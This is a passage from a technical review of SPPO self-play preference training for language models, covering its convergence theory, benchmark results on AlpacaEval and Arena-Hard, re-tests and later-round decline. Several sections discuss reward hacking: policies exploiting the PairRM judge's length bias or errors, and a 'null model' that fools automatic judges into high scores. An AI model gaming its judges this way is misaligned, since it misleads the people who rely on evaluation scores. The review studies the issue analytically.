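The right-hand side is the error of SPPO's constant, KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1}), so the distance grows in every round unless the update changes nothing.

The table follows the three-answer game from its usual starting point, using exact updates and a step size of η = 5, which is large enough to show a full cycle in ten rounds.

| Round | A | B | C | KL from equilibrium to policy | Exploitability of this policy | Exploitability of the average so far |
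|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 1.41 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.0003 | 2.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

The policy moves from A to C, which beats A, then to B and back to A, and gets closer to giving only one answer each time. Every policy beats the one just before it, yet the round-4 policy beats the round-10 policy 65% of the time. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) describes the hidden assumption of self-play as the belief that beating the latest version implies beating all the earlier ones, which is true only if the game is transitive.

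*When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) gives an upper bound on exploitability in terms of the KL divergence. A policy close to equilibrium is therefore hard to exploit, but one further away may be either easier or harder to exploit.

Smaller steps slow the drift but do not reverse it. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study repeated IPO training. When both the samples and the reference model come from the current policy, their update has the same formula as SPPO's exact step, and they prove that the equal mixture in a three-answer cycle is then unstable for every step size. Their stability condition also gives the speed of the drift. With η = 1, a policy near the equal mixture takes about 28 rounds to circle it, and its distance from the mixture (measured in log-probabilities) roughly doubles each time. With η = 0.1, a circuit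 takes about 272 rounds and increases the distance by 7.5%. With sampling noise, the policies still tend towards the boundary, where some options have almost no probability, according to *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021).

The proof doesn't carry over directly to the set of all possible texts, because if the equilibrium π* had full support, even gibberish would have to tie with π*. If some answers lose to π*, then P(π* ≻ π_t) is above one half while the policy still produces them, and the policy can move towards the equilibrium. Once those answers are rare, the policy starts to drift again among the remaining answers.

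Chen, He and colleagues show that the last policy does converge when preferences are strongly transitive. This means that the answers have a clear ranking, and that the preference between any two answers is at least as strong as the preference between any pair ranked within that span. The policy ends up giving only the best answer, which is the equilibrium of such a game, and so loses all its variety.

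### Rules whose last policy converges

The October 2026 survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* notes that convergence of the last policy requires careful, conservative updates. One way to get them is to add a KL penalty to the payoffs. With a reference model μ and a penalty weight τ, the game has a single equilibrium, which satisfies

π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD for this game. Each round first moves the policy towards μ by multiplying π_t(y)^(1−ητ) by μ(y)^(ητ) and rescaling. It then applies the multiplicative-weights update to the resulting mixture, using win rates measured against that mixture. The last policy converges to the penalised equilibrium. Drawing whole answers from the mixture would require its normaliser, so in practice the method approximates the mixture by combining the two models one token at a time.

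Magnetic mirror descent, on which Wang and colleagues build, keeps ordinary sampling:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ [π_t(y) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t))]^(1/(1+ητ)).

If η is small enough relative to τ, the KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ητ per round. Tang and colleagues extend the result to other penalties, provided that η is at most τ and the samples come from the policy being trained.

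This rate is for reaching the penalised equilibrium rather than the original one, so it can't be compared directly with 1/√T. At the penalised equilibrium, an opponent's advantage in the original game can be as large as τ times its distance from μ. For the opponent at 500 nats, limiting exploitability to 0.05 therefore requires τ = 0.0001. With η = τ, reducing the distance to the penalised equilibrium tenfold then takes about 230 million rounds in the worst case. With τ = 0.1 it takes 231 rounds, but the limit on exploitability is 50, which is too large to be useful.

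Wang and colleagues object that the penalised equilibrium fails to reflect people's true preferences. But the unpenalised equilibrium reflects only the judge's preferences. As Tang and colleagues point out, a small model such as PairRM may be wrong about answers unlike those of the reference model, so the penalty can help as well as hurt.

Proximal-point methods can reach the original equilibrium. They use win rates against the new policy in place of the old one:

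π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_{t+1})).

Repeating the earlier calculation shows that the KL divergence from equilibrium now falls by KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) in each round, so the policy spirals inwards. But π_{t+1} appears on both sides of the update, so each step requires solving the penalised game with μ = π_t and τ = 1/η.

Magnetic Preference Optimization solves these games in sequence. In each game, an inner loop of magnetic mirror descent approaches the penalised equilibrium, which becomes the reference model for the next game. Wang and colleagues prove that the sequence of equilibria converges to the equilibrium of the original game. The inner loop has to run nearly to convergence, but it is hard to tell when it has, so they change the reference after a fixed number of iterations. SPPO's exact update corresponds to an inner loop of one step.

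These results treat the probability of each answer as a separate number that training can set freely. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, instead analyse policies whose answer probabilities depend on shared parameters, as a network's do. They find that the last policy from simple self-play with a KL penalty converges if the penalty is strong enough, but that training may be unstable otherwise. Adding a proximal outer loop removes the need for a strong penalty, but requires a second anchor besides the reference model. Their practical version, Nash Prox, uses a moving average of past policies as the second anchor. The target is still the penalised equilibrium, and the proof relies on regularity conditions that they verify for simple parameterisations.

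Optimistic updates need neither a penalty nor an inner loop. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (2018) proves that they decrease the policy's KL divergence from equilibrium until the policy is close to it, whereas the plain update increases the divergence. Chen, Zhou and Du prove fast convergence, but it begins only after an initial phase and requires a full-support equilibrium, which is implausible for a game over all texts.

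### Evidence from language models and preference data

Wu and colleagues compared their trained models using PairRM. Newer SPPO models beat older ones, so the rounds showed no sign of a cycle, although averaging over prompts could hide cycles on individual prompts. But IPO's final model beat SPPO's, so SPPO's last policy had not reached the equilibrium of the game it was trained on. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO exploited PairRM's bias toward long answers. That would explain why GPT-4 ranked SPPO above IPO, but the bias is part of the game that PairRM's preferences define, so SPPO still fell short of that game's equilibrium.

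A developer could check this more directly, with little compute, by using PairRM to choose the best of 16 answers and then comparing that answer with fresh ones from the same policy. The comparison gives a lower bound on the policy's exploitability.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B for safety and got clearly better results when they updated the reference model periodically than when they kept it fixed. They take this as confirmation of their theory, but a safety score does not measure distance from equilibrium. A simpler possible explanation is that a policy with a moving reference is free to move further from its starting point.

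Chen, He and colleagues simulated the updates on tables of preferences rather than training a language model. Each table covered four answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers on several qualities. For each pair of answers, they picked one quality at random and converted the difference in ratings into a probability. They kept 4,924 strongly transitive tables and 118 cyclic ones. In runs of 3,000 rounds, policies on the cyclic tables oscillated more as the settings approached SPPO's, with larger steps and a reference model that follows the current policy. On the transitive tables, the same changes pushed the policies towards a single answer. Only about 2% of the tables were cyclic, even though this construction method favours cycles, so loss of variety looks like the more common risk.

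### What the theorem is still good for

The theorem gives a reason to train on win rates and a form for the loss. The policy-gradient interpretation also justifies the loss, without relying on convergence to an equilibrium. Favouring answers that beat the current policy is a sensible way to improve a model over three rounds, whether or not many more rounds would lead to convergence.

This defence weakens the paper's argument that preference cycles are a reason to abandon Bradley–Terry. Steady improvement against the previous policy adds up to overall improvement when preferences are close to transitive, but that is also when cycles matter least. The argument for optimising wins directly still holds, because it does not depend on cycles.

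Two of Wu and colleagues' comparisons with other methods are harder to defend. They present iterative DPO's lack of a proof of convergence to equilibrium as an advantage for SPPO, but SPPO's own proof guarantees almost nothing after three rounds. They also claim that the multiplicative-weights framework gives SPPO more robust regularisation than IPO has. But that framework weights the penalty for leaving the previous policy by 1/η, so with η = 1000 a policy could move 100 nats in one round for a penalty equal to only 0.1 of win rate.

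## What gains were reported on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and have they held up?

The convergence theorem guarantees almost nothing about the trained models, so the evidence for SPPO is mostly benchmark scores. Wu and colleagues reported large gains over two starting models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a re-test published in 2026 found gains at least as large on AlpacaEval. But SPPO's lead over iterative DPO with the same judge is much smaller, and a stronger starting model, Gemma-2-9B, hardly improved.

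### How AlpacaEval 2.0 produces a score

AlpacaEval 2.0 consists of 805 fixed instructions, chosen to represent what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early open chatbot. The tested model answers each instruction, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares that answer with one GPT-4 Turbo wrote earlier. The judge receives the two answers in random order and returns the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, so GPT-4 Turbo scores 50%.

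This raw score depends heavily on length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise in one test and detailed in another, and its raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for length, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's probabilities for each model:

P(win) = σ(model term + φ · tanh(d) + instruction term).

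The model term represents the model's general strength, and the instruction term accounts for the difficulty of each instruction. The number d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of such differences. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the model's results. Because tanh levels off, extra length matters less as the difference grows. Setting d to zero and averaging the predictions gives the length-controlled (LC) win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's.

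The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range in the same test to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Longer answers keep some of their advantage, as Claude 2.1's LC win rate rose from 25.3% to 30.3% when Dubois and colleagues asked it for as much detail as possible.

With 805 prompts, chance can move a score by several points. At a win rate of 30%, the standard error is about 1.6 points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 2.3 points if their errors are independent, so a gap has to exceed about 4.5 points to be clearly real. In their own evaluations, Tsai and colleagues report standard errors of up to 1.9 points for raw win rates and no more than 0.26 for LC win rates. They warn that the LC figure, which AlpacaEval prints, describes the fit of the regression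 and not the sampling of prompts.

Because all models answer the same prompts, a paired analysis could detect smaller gaps, but Wu and colleagues did not publish one. None of these figures includes the variation between training runs, and measuring it would require training each model several times.

### How Arena-Hard produces a score

Arena-Hard v0.1 has fewer but harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*) sorted 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts into 4,000 topics. They used GPT-4 Turbo to check each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and the need for expert knowledge, discarded prompts with fewer than six, and drew two prompts from each of 250 topics. Most of the resulting 500 prompts are technical problems.

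In Arena-Hard, the opponent is GPT-4-0314, an older GPT-4. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, writes its own solution before rating the two answers on a five-point scale. It judges each prompt twice, with the answers in both orders, giving 1,000 judgements per model. Heavy defeats count for more than narrow ones. A Bradley–Terry fit converts the judgements into a win rate against GPT-4-0314. The Bradley–Terry assumption, which SPPO was meant to avoid, does no harm here because every model faces the same opponent, so preference cycles can't arise.

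Li and colleagues estimate a 95% interval by resampling the judgements. Two judgements of the same prompt are not independent, so 1,000 judgements provide less information than 1,000 separate prompts would. At a score of 30%, the standard error is about 1.4 to 2.0 points, before accounting for the extra weight on heavy defeats.

The original score does not adjust for style. When Li and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B for more detailed answers, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. They also offer a score that adjusts for length and for formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. On that score, the same request lowered the result slightly, from 41.7 to 39.8.

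### The published scores, round by round

The table gives the scores from the conference version, which repeats the preprint's main results. Average length is in characters. Wu and colleagues did not publish Arena-Hard or MT-Bench scores for Llama-3-8B.

| Model | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, start | 17.11 | 14.72 | 1,676 | 12.6 | 7.51 |
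| Round 1 | 24.79 | 23.51 | 1,855 | 18.7 | 7.21 |
| Round 2 | 26.89 | 27.62 | 2,019 | 20.4 | 7.49 |
| Round 3 | 28.53 | 31.02 | 2,163 | 23.3 | 7.59 |
| Llama-3-8B, start | 22.92 | 22.57 | 1,899 | – | – |
| Round 1 | 31.73 | 31.74 | 1,962 | – | – |
| Round 2 | 35.15 | 35.98 | 2,021 | – | – |
| Round 3 | 38.77 | 39.85 | 2,066 | – | – |

Over three rounds the LC win rate rose by 11.4 points for Mistral-7B and by 15.9 points for Llama-3-8B. Both gains are more than five times their standard error, so the choice of prompts cannot explain them. The 10.7-point rise on Arena-Hard is also well beyond chance, although part of it may come from longer or more heavily formatted answers.

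The first round produced about two thirds of Mistral-7B's LC gain and more than half of Llama-3-8B's. Mistral-7B's second and third rounds added 2.1 and 1.6 points, each less than one standard error, although Wu and colleagues describe the later improvements as steady. Llama-3-8B gained another 7.0 points after the first round, about three standard errors, so its later rounds almost certainly helped on this benchmark.

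MT-Bench adds little information. It has 80 multi-turn conversations, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10. Mistral-7B's average fell in the first round but finished 0.08 above its starting value. MT-Bench is unlikely to detect a change that small. When Li and colleagues compared 20 well-known models, it gave non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals for only 22.6% of pairs, against 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 87.4% for Arena-Hard.

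### Tests with known answers

The Open LLM Leaderboard needs no judge because its six datasets have known correct answers. They cover science questions, common sense, general knowledge, school mathematics and resistance to popular falsehoods. SPPO raised Llama-3-8B's average from 68.37 to 70.29 over three rounds. Mistral-7B's average rose from 65.74 to 66.75 after two rounds, then fell to 66.40 after the third.

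More than half of Llama-3-8B's improvement came from a 6.4-point gain on one dataset, TruthfulQA. That result is suspect because UltraFeedback takes some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, as Tsai and colleagues note, and Wu and colleagues trained on nearly all of UltraFeedback without mentioning any filtering. SPPO did not use the correct answers to those questions, but it may have trained the model on the questions. The average gain on the other five datasets is 1.0 point for Llama-3-8B and 0.2 for Mistral-7B.

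On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three rounds of SPPO left Mistral-7B's score nearly unchanged, at 42.7 compared with 41.9 at the start. Three rounds of IPO lowered it to 37.5 and three of DPO to 32.3, while Snorkel's DPO model scored 36.8. The test has 1,319 problems, so the ten-point gap between SPPO and DPO is far larger than the sampling error. These results are better evidence for the SPPO loss than any of its AlpacaEval scores, because GSM8K doesn't depend on a judge's taste and the other methods weakened an ability that SPPO preserved.

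In the paper's introduction, Wu and colleagues call SPPO's gains consistent, in contrast with the decline of iterative DPO and IPO on other benchmarks. They are more cautious in the results section, where they report that all three methods decline on this leaderboard after the first or second round. They suggest that training towards PairRM's preferences may not help general ability and may even harm it.

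### Would DPO have done as well?

Wu and colleagues ran iterative DPO and IPO themselves, with the same prompts, judge and starting model as SPPO. They also tested the model Snorkel had trained with DPO and PairRM. The table gives LC win rates for Mistral-7B.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average length after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 | 2,163 |
| DPO, run by Wu and colleagues | 23.81 | 24.23 | 22.30 | 2,189 |
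| IPO, run by Wu and colleagues | 23.78 | 21.08 | 20.06 | 2,760 |
| DPO, Snorkel's model | – | – | 26.39 | 2,736 |

The text of the conference paper gives IPO's score as 25.45, but the highest value in its own table is 23.78.

After one round, the three losses produce scores within about one point of each other, so nearly all the improvement at that stage comes from their shared method of training on the model's own answers, ranked by PairRM. The similar scores also fit the earlier finding that the three losses push in the same direction at the start of a round. The scores diverge in rounds two and three. SPPO keeps improving, IPO declines in both rounds, and DPO gains slightly in round two before falling below its first-round score in round three.

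SPPO's final AlpacaEval score is 4.3 points above the best DPO result from Wu and colleagues, but only 2.1 points above Snorkel's. Snorkel's model and the DPO baseline used nearly the same method, yet their best scores differ by 2.2 points. How a team runs DPO therefore matters about as much as switching from Snorkel's DPO to SPPO. On Arena-Hard, SPPO leads Snorkel by 23.3 to 20.7, a gap of about one standard error, and on MT-Bench they nearly tie at 7.59 and 7.58.

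Tuning can have an even larger effect. Tsai and colleagues tried two learning rates in each of their experiments and found differences of 5 to 10 points in win rate against an older GPT-4. Wu and colleagues tuned their baselines, but they chose settings by PairRM's win rate, a criterion that may suit one loss better than another.

SPPO has a clearer advantage in how little it changes the model to reach its score. Snorkel's answers are more than a quarter longer than SPPO's, and the SPPO model also had a smaller KL divergence from the starting model on 1,000 held-out prompts. Lowering the step size η from 1000 to 100 gave a similar final win rate with a much smaller divergence. The AlpacaEval gains therefore do not depend on the extreme η used in the main experiments, and 100 looks like the better default.

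### When PairRM judges the models

When PairRM replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, IPO's final model beat SPPO's in 55.2% of comparisons, although its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was more than eight points lower. Wu and colleagues attribute the reversal to PairRM's bias towards long answers.

Length is probably not the whole explanation, because PairRM preferred SPPO in two comparisons where the other model's answers were longer. It preferred SPPO's final model to Snorkel's 52% of the time, although Snorkel's answers are about as long as those of IPO's final model. After round two, it slightly preferred SPPO's answers, which averaged 2,019 characters, to IPO's, which averaged 2,660.

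Another experiment in the paper is also evidence against PairRM simply preferring longer answers. Wu and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt and had PairRM choose the best (best-of-16). For the untrained Mistral-7B, the chosen answers averaged 1,529 characters, compared with 1,676 for the model's ordinary answers. IPO's long answers may be a side effect of exploiting some other weakness in PairRM.

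Best-of-16 raised the LC win rate of every model in the test:

| Model | One answer | Best of 16 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, start | 17.11 | 22.45 | 5.34 |
| Snorkel's DPO model | 26.39 | 29.97 | 3.58 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 24.79 | 28.71 | 3.92 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 26.89 | 31.23 | 4.34 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53 | 32.13 | 3.60 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that SPPO has not over-optimised against PairRM, meaning that higher PairRM scores still bring better answers. The result supports them, at least on this benchmark, because choosing answers by PairRM still improves the GPT-4 Turbo judge's verdicts, which it would not do if SPPO had exhausted PairRM's useful signal.

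The first row also shows that PairRM can deliver nearly half of SPPO's 11.4-point gain without any training, by choosing among 16 answers from the original model. SPPO's practical benefit is that the trained model achieves this improvement, and more, with a single answer.

### Re-testing the released models

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the most useful re-test in *S-SPPO*. They downloaded the SPPO models and scored them with another version of the AlpacaEval judge. They call the two judge versions "GPT-4" and "GPT-4 Turbo", but the configuration file names suggest that both are forms of GPT-4 Turbo. The table compares LC win rates.

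| Model | Original judge | Other judge version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, start | 17.11 | 18.84 |
| Round 1 | 24.79 | 28.80 |
| Round 2 | 26.89 | 32.60 |
| Round 3 | 28.53 | 34.90 |
| Llama-3-8B, start | 22.92 | 28.31 |
| Round 1 | 31.73 | 35.69 |
| Round 2 | 35.15 | 42.24 |
| Round 3 | 38.77 | 44.79 |

The improvement over the starting model holds up under the new judge. It rises from 15.9 to 16.5 points for Llama-3-8B and from 11.4 to 16.1 points for Mistral-7B. Each round again improves on the one before. The re-test also gives stronger evidence that Mistral-7B's later rounds help, since they now add 6.1 points beyond the first round.

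Absolute scores depend on the judge version. The final Llama-3-8B model's score rose from 38.77 to 44.79, a larger change than the final Mistral-7B model's lead over the best DPO or IPO result. Not all of this rise comes from the judge, because Chen and colleagues generated new answers, which were slightly longer. For their own variant of SPPO, they seem to have given both judges the same answers, since the average lengths match exactly, and the scores still rose by 4.1 to 7.7 points. LC win rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same judge version.

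Using a different judge can change the scores even more. Dubois and colleagues scored five models with three judges. The ranking stayed the same, but the LC win rate of one GPT-4 version ranged from 20.5% to 34.3%.

### Did Llama-3-8B get worse on Arena-Hard?

Chen and colleagues also ran the Llama-3-8B models on Arena-Hard v0.1. The score fell from 31.0 after the first round to 30.1 after the second and 29.8 after the third, a decline they describe as a "severe performance collapse".

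The scores do not support that description, because the total fall is 1.2 points and the standard error of the difference between two such scores is 2 to 3 points. Three equally good models would score in this descending order by chance one time in six. The same applies to the MT-Bench averages in the re-test, which fell from 8.01 to 7.97 and then to 7.93.

The lack of improvement on Arena-Hard does need explaining. Between the first and third rounds, the same models gained seven points on AlpacaEval with the original judge and nine with the other version. If those gains reflected better answers in general, Arena-Hard scores should have risen somewhat too. The most likely reason they didn't is that most Arena-Hard prompts are technical. PairRM was close to guessing on the hard-chat and reasoning questions in *RewardBench*, so its comparisons would teach a model little about such problems.

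Mistral-7B did improve on Arena-Hard in every round, but it started from only 12.6. Perhaps a weak model makes enough obvious mistakes for even PairRM to detect them. Chen and colleagues did not list a score for the original Llama-3-8B, so their table does not show how much that model gained in the first round.

SPPO seems to leave school mathematics ability roughly unchanged. When Chen and colleagues re-tested it on GSM8K, Llama-3-8B's score rose from 76.4% to 78.2% after three rounds, whereas Wu and colleagues had found a fall from 75.9% to 74.9%. Both changes are within the sampling error.

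### A stronger starting model

Wu and colleagues later applied SPPO to Google's Gemma-2-9B chat model, with the same prompt source and η of 1000. Before this training, the model had an LC win rate of about 51.1%, roughly level with GPT-4 Turbo. The model card, *Gemma-2-9B-It-SPPO-Iter3*, lists 48.70% after the first round, 50.93% after the second and 53.27% after the third.

The net gain of about 2.2 points and the initial fall are both within the sampling error. The gain is also much smaller than the 11 to 16 points that the other two models gained, which suggests that the recipe adds little to a model this strong. The raw win rate rose from 40.76% to 47.74% between rounds, but the answers also became longer.

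A different method improved Gemma-2-9B far more. *SimPO* (2024) introduced a loss that compares the winning and losing answers by their average log-probability per token, so an answer gains no advantage just from being long. The loss also needs no reference model. With it, Gemma-2-9B reached an LC win rate of 72.4%, a gain of about 21 points.

The difference cannot all be credited to the loss, because the model that ranked the training answers changed too. For Gemma-2-9B, SimPO used ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scored 30 points higher than PairRM on *RewardBench*. *SimPO* reports that ranking the training answers with ArmoRM significantly improved its results in other experiments, with the loss unchanged.

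The paper's main experiments allow a closer comparison of the losses, since they too used PairRM to rank five answers per prompt.

| Starting model and method | LC win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SPPO | 28.53 | 23.3 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, SPPO | 38.77 | 29.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 44.7 | 33.8 |

SimPO reached these scores with a single set of answers from the starting model, whereas SPPO sampled new answers in every round. SimPO leads on AlpacaEval for both models, while on Arena-Hard each method leads for one model. The two teams used different training settings and ran their own evaluations, so a gap of a few points proves little. But the comparison provides no evidence that SPPO's loss, or its three rounds of self-play, produces better results with PairRM than a well-tuned pairwise loss does.

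The experiments suggest that the judge matters more than the loss. With PairRM as the judge, four different losses raised Mistral-7B from 17% to between 24% and 32%. Combining a stronger judge with a different loss added about 19 points on Gemma-2-9B, but no control run changed only SPPO's judge.

### Can the automatic judges be trusted?

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested how high a model could score by deceiving the judge. Its "null model" ignores the prompt and always gives the same carefully constructed text. This model achieved an LC win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on MT-Bench, beating every SPPO model on all three benchmarks.

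There is no evidence that SPPO did anything similar. Its training never used the GPT-4 Turbo judge, so the models had no direct way to learn that judge's weaknesses, and they also kept their scores on tests with known answers. The null model does show, however, that a high win rate isn't proof of quality unless we also look at how the model obtained it.

The training judge, PairRM, is also related to the test judge, GPT-4 Turbo. PairRM was trained partly on GPT-4's ratings, so a policy trained on PairRM's preferences may pick up habits that GPT-4 Turbo rates highly but people do not. The correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena does not rule this out, because Dubois and colleagues calculated it for a broad mix of models, few of which had been trained against a model related to the judge.

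Three of the top 15 systems on the AlpacaEval leaderboard had PairRM in their names, including Snorkel's best-of-16 entry, and each dropped eight places when Dubois and colleagues introduced the length correction. This suggests that PairRM may favor longer responses. SPPO depends less on length than those systems did, but its final Mistral-7B model also has a lower LC win rate than raw win rate.

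SPPO's best model compares differently with GPT-4 on the two benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, the final Llama-3-8B model scored 38.8%, above GPT-4-0314 at 35.3% and Llama-3-70B-Instruct at 34.4%. On Arena-Hard, which compares models directly with GPT-4-0314, it won only about 30% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter model can plausibly give more pleasing answers to everyday requests than an early GPT-4 and still lose clearly on technical problems. Wu and colleagues' claim to outperform larger models holds only for everyday requests.

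### Use in 2026

Researchers still use both benchmarks in 2026, mainly to compare training methods on small open models. Chen and colleagues (ICML 2026) kept Arena-Hard v0.1 to match the original SPPO experiments. Keeping the same benchmarks makes old and new methods easier to compare, but it also means that judge models from 2023 and 2024 score the new methods. The scores are a poor guide to how a model compares with current systems.

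The 2026 study of Direct Nash Optimization by Tsai and colleagues shows the same pattern, since all its experiments date from 2024. They used the AlpacaEval prompts but made GPT-4o both the judge and one of the opponents, so their scores are not comparable with the official ones. Three rounds of Direct Nash Optimization raised Llama-3.1-8B's score against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. Their own SPPO run finished at 31.3%, slightly below the starting model.

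That result is too weak to count as a failed replication. The difference of 0.4 points is well within the sampling error, and the average answer length stayed almost the same, which suggests that training barely changed the model. Tsai and colleagues tried only two learning rates for SPPO and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. They state that they draw no conclusion about SPPO from the run.

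Tsai and colleagues checked for leaked test prompts and found 13 of the 805 AlpacaEval instructions word for word in UltraFeedback, the prompt collection Wu and colleagues used for training. Even if training had turned all 13 from certain losses into certain wins, the raw win rate would have risen by only 1.6 points. Exact copies therefore cannot explain SPPO's gains on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, although the search did not cover prompts that were similar but not identical.

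## Why do scores stall or fall in later rounds, and what do RSPO and S-SPPO change?

The published SPPO runs stopped after three rounds, when AlpacaEval scores were still rising. Tang and colleagues repeated the Mistral-7B run with SPPO's default settings and continued it for nine rounds. Average length is in characters.

| Round | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.36 | 24.04 | 1,802 |
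| 2 | 28.38 | 27.43 | 1,909 |
| 3 | 29.17 | 29.75 | 2,051 |
| 4 | 28.45 | 30.20 | 2,257 |
| 5 | 27.93 | 30.11 | 2,301 |
| 6 | 28.03 | 30.99 | 2,435 |
| 7 | 25.46 | 28.25 | 2,471 |
| 8 | 22.94 | 28.26 | 2,691 |
| 9 | 24.47 | 28.57 | 3,402 |

The LC win rate peaks in round three and then stalls. It varies by at most 1.2 points from round three to round six, well within the sampling error. The last three rounds average 4.1 points less than the four before them. This is probably a real decline, although it comes from a single training run.

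Most of the decline appears only after correcting for length. Between rounds three and eight, the raw win rate as judged by GPT-4 Turbo fell by 1.5 points and the length-controlled (LC) win rate fell by 6.2, while the answers grew 31% longer. The later answers' raw win rate therefore depended more on their length.

### Over-optimisation

Tang and colleagues suspect over-optimisation, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of becoming more helpful. The judge, PairRM, was trained on other models' answers and may be unreliable on text unlike them.

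SPPO does little to keep the policy near its starting point, because each round measures log-ratios against π_t, which earlier rounds have already moved. T exact updates reweight the starting model by exp(ηT · P(y ≻ π̄_T)), just as RLHF reweights the reference model by e^(r(y)/β). T rounds of SPPO therefore correspond to a KL penalty of weight 1/(ηT), which is one ninth as large after nine rounds as after one.

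Long answers are one way to exploit PairRM, which may not process text beyond its limit of 412 tokens per answer, or roughly 1,650 characters of English. The average answer in round nine was about twice that long.

Repeated prompts could also explain the stall, even if the judge is not at fault. Tang and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, used a third of the prompts in each round, so they had to reuse prompts from round four onwards. The LC win rate stops rising at the same point. They present over-optimisation as a hypothesis. A direct test would track PairRM's ratings over the nine rounds. If over-optimisation is the cause, these should keep improving while AlpacaEval scores fall. Tang and colleagues did not publish that comparison.

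### The RSPO penalty

Regularized Self-Play Policy Optimization (RSPO) adds one term to the SPPO loss:

RSPO loss(π) = SPPO loss(π) + λ · R(π, μ).

Here μ is the reference model, which stays fixed through all rounds. R measures how far the policy has moved from μ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Tang and colleagues tested three choices of R. The first is the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ μ), which RLHF uses. The second is the forward KL divergence, KL(μ ‖ π), which swaps the two policies. The third is the χ² divergence, which is half the average of (π(y)/μ(y) − 1)² over answers from μ.

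Two small cases show how they differ. In the middle column, the reference model gives each of two answers half the time, and the policy gives one of them 99% of the time. The right-hand column swaps the two models' probabilities.

| Penalty | Policy almost drops a common answer | Policy adopts a rare answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Forward KL | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| χ² | 0.48 | 12.1 |

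Reverse KL and χ² mainly penalise answers that the reference model would rarely give, which are the ones PairRM is most likely to misjudge. Forward KL mainly penalises a loss of variety.

In training, RSPO has to estimate each penalty from samples. For reverse KL, it squares log(π(y)/μ(y)) for every sampled answer, which amounts to a second regression with a target of zero. The two regressions combine into one. If t is SPPO's target for an answer, and d is the amount by which the answer's log-probability already exceeds its value under μ, the combined target is

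(t − λd) / (1 + λ).

In round one d is zero, so RSPO with this penalty is SPPO with η divided by 1 + λ and the loss multiplied by 1 + λ. In later rounds the penalty pulls back answers that have already gained probability. With λ = 0.5, the value Tang and colleagues used for Mistral-7B, an answer that has gained 30 since training began has its target lowered from +180 to +110. The push on it at the start of the round falls by only 8%, from 180 to 165.

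These figures assume that RSPO kept SPPO's η of 1000, which is consistent with its use of SPPO's default settings. At that step size, the penalty for a policy that moves 100 nats from the reference model is equivalent to losing only 0.05 of win rate.

### When does the last policy converge?

RSPO's convergence theorem requires fresh samples, a step size no larger than the penalty weight, and a penalty that curves at least as sharply as the negative entropy, the sum of π(y) · log π(y). The curvature of that sum for each answer is 1/π(y), and reverse KL has the same curvature.

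Forward KL fails the condition, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, because its curvature, μ(y)/π(y)², is too small for any answer that the policy gives more often than the reference model does. Mixing it with reverse KL solves the problem, since forward KL is convex and can only add curvature. χ² also appears to fail the condition, although Tang and colleagues say it meets it, because its curvature, 1/μ(y), is too small for answers that the policy gives less often than the reference model does.

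The step size is a bigger obstacle to applying the theorem. With η = 1000 and penalty weights of at most 1, the experiments miss the required ratio by a factor of at least a thousand, so the theorem covers none of the trained models, whichever penalty they used. This weakens Tang and colleagues' suggestion that forward KL lowers win rates because it breaks the curvature condition.

### What did RSPO gain?

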